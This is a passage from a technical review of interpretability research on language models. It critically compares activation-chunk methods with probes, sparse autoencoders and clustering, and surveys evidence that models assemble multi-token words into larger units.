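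PA would have succeeded with different coordinates. If the analyst had recorded half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers, "of" would be (1, 2) or (1, −2), and other words would still be (0, 0). PA could then keep the first coordinate, which is 1 for "of" and 0 for other words. This dependence on coordinates is a serious weakness because the coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary, as explained in the earlier discussion of privileged bases. A probe that can use any direction finds the same boundary in either set of coordinates.

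Linear methods can fail too. If a word has states at +1 and −1 on some coordinate and all other words are at 0, no single threshold separates the word from the others, and the difference of means may be zero. Two balls, one around each group of states, could identify the word. So could a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new state using the labels of the most similar training states.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, provide some evidence on how often this matters. They compared five kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline is about China or a sentence is grammatical. In the layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B where the probes worked best, logistic regression, a linear probe, scored highest on more tasks than any other method, including nearest neighbours. So a flat boundary is usually a good place to start, though some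 concepts may well have several separate states.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

In their NeurIPS slides, Wu and colleagues state that chunks decode concepts better than "the Best SAE Latents", the individual units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that do best at the task. The result is useful, but the comparison favours PA, which uses labels to set the centre, the neurons and the radius for each concept. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, which can only help to pick a unit afterwards.

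The paper doesn't compare PA with other methods that learn from labels, though these are the natural comparisons. PA beats single SAE units, but this doesn't show that it is better than a probe, or that treating concepts as chunks adds anything to simpler ways of using the same labels.

The best evidence on how these competing methods perform comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a different research group. It covers 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 short texts that contain it, and another 72 texts served as negative examples. The test set also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as a sentence about the big cheese at a company for the concept "cheese".

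The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. The first column of scores averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models, and the second is for one of those layers.

| Method | Use of labels | Average | Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | to compute a direction | 0.942 | 0.946 |
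| Linear probe | to learn a direction | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| SAE unit chosen with labels | to pick a unit | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Bag of words | to weight words in the text | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | none | 0.695 | 0.755 |

Most of the gap between SAEs and probes disappears when labels help to choose the unit. The low score in the last row is therefore partly due to problems with the descriptions, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Difference-in-means and the probe still score higher, and the difference between those two isn't statistically significant. Since a method as simple as difference-in-means can beat the best SAE unit, PA's win over such units is not strong evidence for chunking.

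The bag of words does about as well as the chosen SAE unit, even though it uses only word counts and nothing from inside the model. High scores on detection tests in general may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the texts. This concern is stronger for the chunking experiments, where the concept is itself a word.

Good detection doesn't guarantee control over the model either. Wu, Arora and colleagues also added each direction to the hidden states to steer the model towards the concept, and graded the results from 0 to 2. Although difference-in-means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, they averaged 0.239 and 0.098 at steering. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

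AxBench tests one SAE unit at a time, but an analyst can also train a probe on many units together. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with the 16 or 128 units whose activations differed most between positive and negative examples. Using more units gave better results, which suggests that testing a single unit understates what an SAE contains. But the SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks, and they had no consistent advantage when the researchers reduced the training data, made one answer rare or corrupted some of the labels.

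The size of the SAE advantage also depended on the baseline. All these probes read only the last token of a text. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers instead took each SAE unit's highest value over the whole text, and the SAE probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, that share fell to 8.7%. No one has yet compared PA with rival methods strengthened in this way.

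One SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, so it detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. The "cheese" chunk may also detect a word rather than an idea, and testing it on "cheddar" or the French word "fromage" could help settle this.

The other case was distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text. A unit that fires mostly on punctuation reached 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe picked up the same shortcut. PA can also pick up such shortcuts, as the earlier example of "cheese" in sentences about food showed.

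*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests another reason why single SAE units can be weak detectors. The penalty that keeps most units at zero also shrinks the values of those that stay active. This may reduce the contrast that detection depends on between the strongest responses and moderate ones.

Research from 2026 has narrowed the gap but has not closed it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes a method that, like PA, uses regions. It groups similar hidden states without labels, then uses labels to pick the group that best matches each concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the method scored 0.937 on AxBench, compared with 0.911 for the chosen SAE unit and 0.946 for both difference-in-means and the probe.

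This is encouraging for the idea of regions. It also supports PA's use of averages, since the score fell to 0.832 when Rumbelow represented each group by one of its members instead of by its average. But the method grades states by how closely they point in the direction of the average. Unlike PA, it doesn't select neurons or require a state to fall within a fixed radius, which are the parts of PA that cause the most trouble in the examples above.

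Improvements to SAEs have had less effect on detection. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new variant on 113 labelled tasks, using probes with up to five units. The variant scored 0.004 lower in AUROC than a standard SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAEs can outperform simple baselines when their features are chosen with the help of labels. This challenges the AxBench results for steering, but not for detection.

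### Control tasks

A probe can score well because it is good at learning, even if the hidden states contain nothing relevant. A linear probe on LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 weights, so it can almost always fit the roughly 300 words of the cheese passage perfectly, even with random labels. Its accuracy on new text is more informative, but a probe can also do well there by memorising which label goes with which word.

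To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one for a probe that predicts parts of speech. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the text to match. "Walk" might become an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words, because the labels have nothing to do with grammar. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

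*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the measure based on these tasks, seems misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Part of the reason may be that the hidden states identify each word, which would give a probe what it needs to look up the word's random label.

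The remedy is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that a probe trained on them could use position but nothing else. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

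PA would need different controls for different claims. The original method of building a control doesn't help when the concept is a single word. The label "cheese" already marks one word, so labelling a randomly chosen word instead would create the same kind of task. PA could do both tasks using only the identity of the token.

PA becomes informative when a concept covers several words. An analyst could run it on "cheese", "butter", "cream" and "yogurt" as a single concept, then on many random groups of four equally common words. Each run should include the search over 40 tolerances, so that tuning doesn't give the dairy words an unfair advantage. If PA detects the dairy words much more accurately than the random groups, the hidden states for related words must be closer together than those for unrelated words.

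When the concept is an upcoming word, PA might detect the current token instead of a prediction. For example, "and" often comes before "cake" in the training passage. To test for this, the analyst could shuffle the labels that record whether "cake" comes next, but only among positions with the same current token. PA could still use the current token with the shuffled labels, so any advantage for the real labels would have to come from something else in the hidden state.

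PA has less freedom than a probe to fit the labels in such tests. Once the labels have fixed the average, PA can select from at most 40 sets of neurons, while a probe can adjust thousands of weights. A low score on a control task would therefore be weaker evidence in favour of PA than of a probe, and the comparison should also include each method's score on the real task.

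## Chunks found without labels

Population averaging finds only concepts that an analyst has already marked in the text. For text without labels, Wu and colleagues propose unsupervised chunk discovery (UCD), which learns a set of vectors such that each hidden state points in nearly the same direction as one of them. They describe the task as finding clusters, and UCD is essentially a standard clustering method. Other researchers have clustered hidden states before and since, so there is evidence on how well this works from outside the chunking experiments.

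### A familiar clustering method

UCD records $M$ hidden states at one layer and learns a dictionary of $K$ vectors by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \max_{k}\ \frac{D_k^{\top}X_m}{\|D_k\|\,\|X_m\|}$$

Here $X_m$ is the $m$-th hidden state and $D_k$ is the $k$-th dictionary vector, which has as many coordinates as a hidden state. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss takes only the highest cosine for each hidden state, averages these values and negates the average, so training lowers the loss by turning the dictionary vectors towards the states they match. The analyst chooses $K$ in advance.

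Because the formula divides by both lengths, the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) are the same to UCD. One can scale every vector to length one without changing the loss, and for two vectors $x$ and $d$ of length one,

$$\|x-d\|^2 = 2 - 2\,d^{\top}x = 2 - 2\cos(d,x)$$

The dictionary vector with the highest cosine is therefore also the nearest one, so maximising the average cosine minimises the average squared distance to the nearest vector. This is the objective of spherical k-means, the version of k-means clustering for points on the surface of a sphere. The usual algorithm alternates between assigning each state to its nearest vector and replacing each vector with the average of the states assigned to it, rescaled to length one.

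A well-trained UCD vector is thus the average direction of a group of hidden states. It is much like the centre that population averaging computes, except that an algorithm chooses the group. UCD also drops two parts of the researchers' own definition of an activation chunk. It uses all the neurons instead of a selected subset, and it has no radius, so every hidden state is assigned to a vector, however poor the match.

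### How much of a state one vector captures

UCD resembles a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds each hidden state from a single direction. If $d$ has length one, the best coefficient is $d^{\top}x$, and the squared error that remains is

$$\|x - (d^{\top}x)\,d\|^2 = \|x\|^2\,(1-\cos^2(d,x))$$

For example, the state (3, 4) and the dictionary vector (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. The multiple of the vector closest to the state is (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 4). The error's squared length is 16, which is 64% of the state's squared length of 25, matching 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The two objectives still differ somewhat, because UCD averages cosines instead of squared cosines and gives long and short states equal weight.

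At layer 10 of LLaMA-3-8B, the group reports that the best-match cosines cluster around 0.5, with another peak near 1. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, too wide to count as "nearly the same direction". The best vector explains only a quarter of such a state's squared length. Two states on opposite sides of a dictionary vector, each 60 degrees from it, are 120 degrees apart, yet UCD gives them the same label.

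Hidden states are not spread evenly in all directions. If they were, a cosine of 0.5 would be far above chance, because the best of 2,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.05. Rumbelow points out that the states in a residual stream share a large common offset, which makes any two of them look similar. Rumbelow therefore subtracts an average before computing cosines, but the published UCD loss does not.

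The offset alone could produce the figure of 0.5. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared offset of length 1 and an individual part of length 1.73 at right angles to it. The total length is 2, so each state has a cosine of 0.5 with the offset. A dictionary with a single vector would then match every state at 0.5 without finding any clusters. Running UCD with one vector, or subtracting the average first, would be an easy way to check whether something like this happens at layer 10.

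The group attributes the peak near 1 to predictable tokens. Some of it may also come from how the experiment divided the text. Each prompt ran from the start of a sentence up to the current word, and LLaMA's state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. If two sentences both begin "It was", LLaMA's state at "was" is identical in both, as is its state at "It", so one dictionary vector can exactly match both occurrences of either word.

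### Parts of speech in *Emma*

To test UCD, Wu and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B read Jane Austen's *Emma* and trained 2,000 vectors for each layer. In the early layers, commas tended to share chunks with other commas and adjectives with other adjectives, but in later layers they split into different chunks. The researchers then used an automatic tagger to label each of the first 5,000 words with a part of speech, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. In every layer, they correlated each vector with each tag and plotted the highest correlation for each tag. Some tags correlated almost perfectly with a vector, and the correlations were highest in the earlier layers.

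Picking the best of 2,000 candidates inflates a correlation, but too little to explain a strong match with a common tag. Over 5,000 words, two unrelated series typically have a correlation of about 0.014, positive or negative, and the best of 2,000 unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.05.

A rare tag can easily reach a high correlation. With 5,000 words and 2,000 vectors, the average vector covers two or three tagged words. If a tag occurs only twice, and one of those two words happens to have a vector to itself, the correlation is 0.71. For a broad class, the correlation can be low even when a vector covers only words in that class. If 600 of the words are singular nouns and one vector covers 20 of them and nothing else, its correlation with the tag is only 0.17. The highest correlation for a tag therefore depends heavily on how many words carry the tag and how many vectors share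 them.

A vector can also match a tag by recognising a word. Wu and colleagues give possessive nouns as an example of a tag for which some chunks are "purely responsible". The tag set has no category for possessive nouns, but it has one for the possessive ending, which is nearly always the separate token *'s*. If they mean that tag, a vector could match it by detecting one token. Choosing the best vector on half of the text and measuring its correlation on the other half would control for chance matches. Comparing the vector with a list of each word's most common tag would show how much it captures beyond word identity.

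The experiment gives good evidence that some directions learned without grammatical labels correspond to grammatical classes. It gives much weaker evidence that the model represents those classes separately from the words in them, and no evidence that a chunk affects the model's processing, because it measured correlations without intervening on the model.

The group also varied the dictionary size from 500 to 8,000 vectors and found that more vectors did not reliably lower the loss. A fixed number of chunks in the model can't explain this, because on the states used for training, the lowest possible loss never rises when the dictionary grows: one could keep the old vectors and add others. Training probably didn't find the best dictionary. A likely cause is that a vector moves only when it is the best match for some state, so one that starts in a bad place may never move.

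In Rumbelow's method, the analyst sets a distance instead of the number of regions, and any hidden state farther than this from all existing regions starts a new one. The distance still determines the count, which ranged from 226 to 18,674 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection on AxBench was best at 5,796 regions and slightly worse at 18,674, so finer divisions don't always help. The regions also depended on the order in which the method received the text. Rumbelow matched regions between runs and found that the fifth rated least stable, by a score computed in advance, had average cosines of only about 0.6 with their counterparts, compared with about 0.8 for the fifth rated most stable.

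### What other clustering studies found

Researchers were clustering the hidden states of language models before the chunking papers. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) recorded the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer from Google, for about 210,000 words of news text. For each layer, they repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the variation within groups, until 1,000 clusters remained. They left out function words, words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. This kept a single frequent word from filling a cluster, which is a risk in the *Emma* experiment.

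Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful. The standard was fairly lenient, since any shared linguistic property counted, even a common prefix. Some clusters still reflected subtle distinctions, such as between decimal numbers used as percentages and those used as sums of money. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their words had the same tag. A test based on parts of speech would therefore miss much of what people could recognise in the clusters.

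Dalvi and colleagues also tried to assign new words to the existing clusters. They first gave each word to the cluster with the nearest average, but this worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the clusters did better, with a precision of 75%, and they used its most confident predictions to label nearly a million words. Irregular shapes are also a problem for UCD, because it assigns every state to the nearest vector and would therefore cut an irregular group into pieces or mix it with its neighbours. The problem may be less severe for UCD because it compares directions, while Dalvi and colleagues used ordinary distances. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later used clusters from their method to explain a model's predictions.

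In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran k-means with cosine similarity on an early, 256-neuron layer of an image classifier. They scored each direction by using another network to measure the similarity between the five images that activated it most strongly. On this scale, where values closer to zero are better, the k-means directions averaged −0.0159 and the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188. Both beat single neurons. They also analysed recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and brain scans of people, and again found clusters easier to interpret than individual recorded units.

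This score probably favours clustering. K-means groups images that resemble one another in everything the layer represents, so the images closest to a cluster's centre should look alike. A sparse autoencoder direction may represent one property, such as a curved edge, that otherwise different images share. The clusters also had an advantage over neurons in a network with random weights, but training shifted what the clusters captured from low-level properties like colour towards the kind of object in the picture.

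The LessWrong forum post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* reports a similar result for language models. The author centred a million hidden states from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaled them to length one and clustered them. A language model then had to distinguish between 20 passages from one cluster and 20 passages that each came from a different cluster. It succeeded about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the features of a sparse autoencoder. But each of the 64 largest clusters had about 161,000 passages from which to take the best 20, while the average autoencoder feature had 39. As the author acknowledges, the autoencoder's passages therefore included many weak examples. The author reports finding no earlier work of this kind on language models apart from Rumbelow's, although Dalvi and colleagues had done something very similar.

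None of these comparisons tests whether a network could work with the cluster vectors in place of its own hidden states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built transformers that must work with vectors from a learned codebook. At chosen places in the network, they replaced each activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codebook vectors that had the highest cosines with it, then trained the whole network with these replacements. With $k = 1$, the selection rule is the same as UCD's.

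The researchers first used number sequences generated by a finite automaton with 100 states. Some codebook vectors, or codes, came to represent particular states and identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When they swapped the code for one state with the code for another in the MLP layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those of the new state. The effect of this swap is stronger evidence than any correlation with grammar, but training had forced this network to use the codes.

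The restriction also reduced performance. With one code at a time in both the attention and MLP blocks, the share of valid transitions in generated sequences fell from 96.8% to 63.7%, but it recovered to 95.8% with 128 codes. A language model with 410 million parameters and eight codes per attention head predicted the next token about as well as an ordinary one with 160 million. Performance was much worse when Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the codes to match its activations. UCD also leaves the model fixed, so this result suggests that the part of a hidden state not captured by its nearest vectors often affects the model's output. Most later work on dictionaries has used sparse autoencoders, which leave the original network intact and let the strength of each feature vary.

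### What chunking adds to clustering

UCD scores each hidden state separately, so shuffling the states from *Emma* would not change its loss for any given dictionary. Each state does depend on the words that came before it, but UCD doesn't use the order of the states. Order was essential in the experiment with eight-month-old infants, who would have had no words to learn if the syllables had been shuffled. The hierarchical chunking model, PARSER and discrete sequence chunking also depend on order.

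Clusters also differ from psychological chunks in grouping items that are alike rather than items that occur together. The syllables of "bidaku" form a chunk even though they sound nothing alike. One of BERT's clusters groups place names, although a sentence usually contains only one of them. Psychologists would call such a group a category. The hierarchy that Dalvi and colleagues found is also made of categories, with British and American rock bands joining to form a cluster of rock bands, whereas in a hierarchy of chunks, letters form words and words form phrases.

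UCD keeps two ideas from chunking theory, searching for recurring patterns and describing a continuous process with a limited set of symbols. K-means does both without relying on psychology. The theory may have helped motivate the method, but so far it hasn't led to a prediction about UCD's results that wouldn't follow from clustering alone.

Once every hidden state has a label, a text becomes a string of labels, and one could next apply the merging step of discrete sequence chunking to that string. Wu and colleagues leave multi-token chunks to future work. The LessWrong author's software lets a person build such strings by hand and search for passages that match them. For example, a person can search for passages where a cluster for "was" and "were" is followed by one for verbs of inauguration and then one for "in".

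Merging the tokens themselves would be the obvious baseline, because phrases like "of the" are frequent in the text regardless of how the model processes them. Merged labels would be more informative if they grouped phrases that use different words but that the model treats alike.

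## Whether language models group tokens into larger units

Tokenizers often split words in unhelpful places. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which give little indication that the word relates to north and east. The model has to combine the four pieces before it can use the word. If it then handles the result as one thing, it has formed a unit of its own. Such a unit would be much closer to a psychological chunk than is a pattern that an analyst picks out of the model's activity.

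Several findings would suggest that a model groups a word's tokens into one unit. The hidden state at the word's last token should identify the whole word, since earlier states can't depend on later tokens. The individual tokens should become harder to read from that state. The model should also be able to use the state in new contexts and copy the word as a whole when repeating it.

### Pieces that fade

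In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the current token, the next one, or one of the previous three from a single hidden state. They trained a separate set of probes for each layer on 428,000 tokens of general text, then tested them on the names in 5,063 factual prompts and on about 80,600 multi-token words from Wikipedia. At the last token of a name or word, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the first few layers, which did not happen at other tokens.

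To find units in ordinary text, they turned this effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. At each token, they measured how much less probability the probes gave to each of the two preceding tokens at layer 9 than at layer 1. At the last token, they also measured this drop for the token itself. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ adds up the drops for tokens inside the sequence and $D_{\text{out}}$ adds up those for tokens before it. For "Calgary", which Llama-2-7B reads as "Cal", "g" and "ary", four of the seven drops concern tokens inside the word and three concern tokens before it. If the first four are 0.8 each and the other three are 0.1 each, the score is (3.2 − 0.3)/7 = 0.41.

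Feucht and colleagues divided 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and found about 1,800 candidate units for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but these words and names covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the candidates were words or names. The researchers suggest that this model groups longer expressions because its token vocabulary is four times as large, but no independent list of its units exists to test this.

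The score also measures more than fading. In a two-token sequence, only two of the five drops are for tokens inside the sequence, so fading alone can't raise the score above 0.4. But "storm", one of the top sequences for Llama-2-7B, has two tokens and scores 0.716. Under the published formula, much of that score must come from the tokens before "storm" becoming easier to read.

### Words assembled from pieces

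Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked directly for representations of whole words. They compared 10,000 English words with nonwords made by shuffling pieces between words, keeping first pieces first and last pieces last. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the two groups in Llama-2-7B with up to 89% accuracy from the state at the last token, but only 61% from the state at the token before it. The difference therefore appears mainly once the word is complete.

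They also split ordinary single-token words, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In the middle layers, the state at the last piece was closer to the model's input vector for the intact word than to any other token's vector in more than 80% of cases. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such vector, so the researchers inserted the last token's state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model wrote the right word 64% of the time with states from the best layers, and 77.4% of the words could be recovered from at least one layer.

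Probes on Llama-2-7B could no longer reliably identify a word's tokens, but the same model could often reproduce all of them from one state. "Erasure" may therefore be too strong a term for this fading. The model seems to store the word in a form it can unpack later, much as a chess player who remembers a formation can put each piece back.

The repetition test can overstate how well a model groups tokens, because some words can be guessed from their last piece. A state that contained only "appiness" would still suggest "happiness" or "unhappiness". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) also points to evidence that familiar word associations can override what an inserted state contains. To avoid asking the model to generate the word, Gong, Huang and Wang split 500 single-token words into fragments, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and had models read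 each split word in a fixed prompt followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. From the states in that later sentence, they computed a vector for the word and compared it with reference directions for all 500 intact words. The right word ranked first in at least 98% of cases in each of five models. With vectors made from the fragments alone, it ranked first in at most 66.8% of cases.

Kaplan and colleagues provided the best evidence of reuse by adding the assembled states to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary. They converted the state for each multi-token word into new input and output vectors, then adjusted these in a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly with the new vocabulary, compared with 53.5% originally. When the new vectors were averages of the pieces' vectors, accuracy fell to 21.1%. The model could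 thus use the assembled states in place of the original tokens, and these states contained much information that the averages lacked.

How the model assembles words is less settled. Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces at the last token and MLP blocks then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". In one test, they split words like "eating" into a stem and an ending and removed the few MLP outputs that matched the whole word. They could then identify only 18% of the words from the hidden state, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

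In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used closely matched pairs of words to separate the two steps. Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". They copied the attention output at "or" from successful runs like the first into failed runs like the second, and measured how far the late hidden state moved towards that of the successful word. Copying at the model's second layer (layer 1) closed 53% of the gap. In ordinary two-word phrases, which need no assembly, a similar swap closed only about 6%. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Both steps also appeared in eleven other models.

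Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval from a lexicon because gradually scaling up the MLP's output had a smooth effect. This is weak evidence, since gradually scaling up a vector from a lookup table would also have a smooth effect. A better test would vary the MLP's input and look for a sudden jump in its output. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to, since Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors.

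Assembly can fail, and the failures change the model's predictions. When Llama-2-7B receives "advanced" split into "ad" and "vanced", it predicts continuations like "technology". When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". However, all the words Busigin and Pinter tested also exist as single tokens, so the study can't establish that the model assembles "northeastern" in the same way.

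Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found signs of a hierarchy. In their example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model can repeat "Lay" from the state at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at the third token in the fifth layer. This resembles small chunks joining into larger ones, but "Lay" would come first even without such joining, because it is shorter and complete one token earlier. Busigin and Pinter tested whether the middle pieces matter by replacing their states with those from failed runs. The replacement lowered the quality of the final state by at most 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. The middle pieces evidently help, but the model doesn't seem to need to build them into larger units first.

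### Copying by word and by token

An attention block has several heads, each of which moves information between positions differently. Some heads, called induction heads, help a model repeat earlier text. If "ax" followed "w" earlier, an induction head makes "ax" more likely after the next "w". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether other heads copy whole words.

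One experiment used prompts containing a string of random tokens, a multi-token name, and then the same string again, so that the name should come next. "Waxwing", for example, consists of "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens, which left nothing to copy, and then restored one attention head's original output at the position just before the second "w". A head that copies one token at a time should make only "w" more likely. Some heads also raised the probability of "ax" one step later, which suggests that they carried the whole word. When random tokens took the place of the name, no head had even a third as large an effect on the second token. The word-copying heads also tended to attend to the last token of the word, where the representation of the whole word should be, while the token-copying heads attended to the next token to copy.

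Disabling the two groups of heads had different effects. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without the word-copying heads, the model did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

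They also took the outputs of the top 80 word-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to produce the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese.

This is strong evidence that the model has units of its own, because parts of the model move them as wholes. But the units are probably meanings rather than groups of tokens, since the Chinese word has different tokens from the Spanish one. The two groups of heads also differed on single-token words, though less strongly, so the word-copying heads may specialise in meaning in general, not just the meaning of multi-token words. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models.

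### Phrases and stories

There is less evidence for units larger than words and names. Gong and colleagues looked for phrases that a model has to infer because they are not in the prompt. For example, a model asked for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light should infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon". Their method ranks candidate phrases by how well each phrase's vector matches the hidden state. Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, the right phrase was among the top ten entries 36.6% of the time with one version of the method and 54.5% with another. Replacing one phrase's vector with another's shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the replacement. So at least some phrases seem to have their own representations, which affect later steps.

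Wu and colleagues also looked for the structure of a story in LLaMA-3-8B. They applied population averaging to the model's hidden states at the ends of sentences in 20 short stories in which someone visits a place that serves food, buys something, eats it and reacts. Another 13 stories that did not follow this schema served as controls. The researchers then tested the resulting activation chunks on 18 new stories that followed the schema and 15 that didn't. The chunks were active at sentence ends only in the stories that followed the schema.

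The simplest alternative explanation is that the chunks respond to vocabulary. A state at a full stop contains information about the sentence before it, so a chunk for "eats it" might respond to any sentence about eating. The prompt appendix includes the cheese passages but not the stories, so readers can't check how often the controls mention food. A better control would use the same sentences in a different order, with the character reacting first and visiting last. One could also test the chunks on a story about borrowing and reading a library book, which has a similar structure but no food.

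The sample is also small. If a detector classified 28 of the 33 test stories correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 69% to 93%. Looking at several sentences per story doesn't fully solve this, because sentences from one story aren't independent.

Even a perfect result would show only that similar moments in different stories produce similar states, which would make "eating the food" a category. For the model to treat the whole schema as a unit, its steps would have to be linked, for example through a state at the end of the visit that leads it to predict a purchase.

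### Temporal Feature Analysis

Words and stories unfold over time, but the usual methods for finding features look at one position at a time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that sparse autoencoders have an assumption about time built into them. The training loss is a sum over positions, and minimising a sum is equivalent to maximising a product with one factor per position. In Bayesian terms, the sparsity penalty $R$ then corresponds to the prior

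$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

where $z_t$ lists the feature coefficients at position $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A product of this kind means that the positions are independent, so the features active at one token are no guide to those at the next.

Real activations are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, 500 random directions would account for about 12%. The assumption of independence is only a prior, though, and data can override it. If a story about Paris keeps some feature present for ten tokens, a sparse autoencoder can activate that feature on all ten, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so consistently.

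Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

The predictable part, $x_{p,t}$, comes from a weighted average of features at earlier positions. A learned attention mechanism sets the weights by comparing those positions with the current activation. This part isn't a true forecast, because the weights depend on the activation being predicted. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes the remainder, the new part $x_{n,t}$, which is the only part that has to be sparse.

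The method reconstructed activations from the model Gemma-2-2B about as well as standard sparse autoencoders did. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. This may be because the predictable part contains a large vector common to nearly all positions, which would add length but not variance.

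Lubana and colleagues tested the method on 50 garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong reading. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun but is the verb. Each sentence had an unambiguous control, such as "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable part, the similarities between subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, whereas in standard sparse autoencoders they changed considerably. Clustering the predictable part also grouped words according to the correct reading.

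This probably does not show the model resolving the ambiguity. Its state at "man" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the boat" or "sat down", so the later words can't make that state favour the correct reading. A code that ignored the difference between the two versions would also produce stable similarities.

### Events in stories

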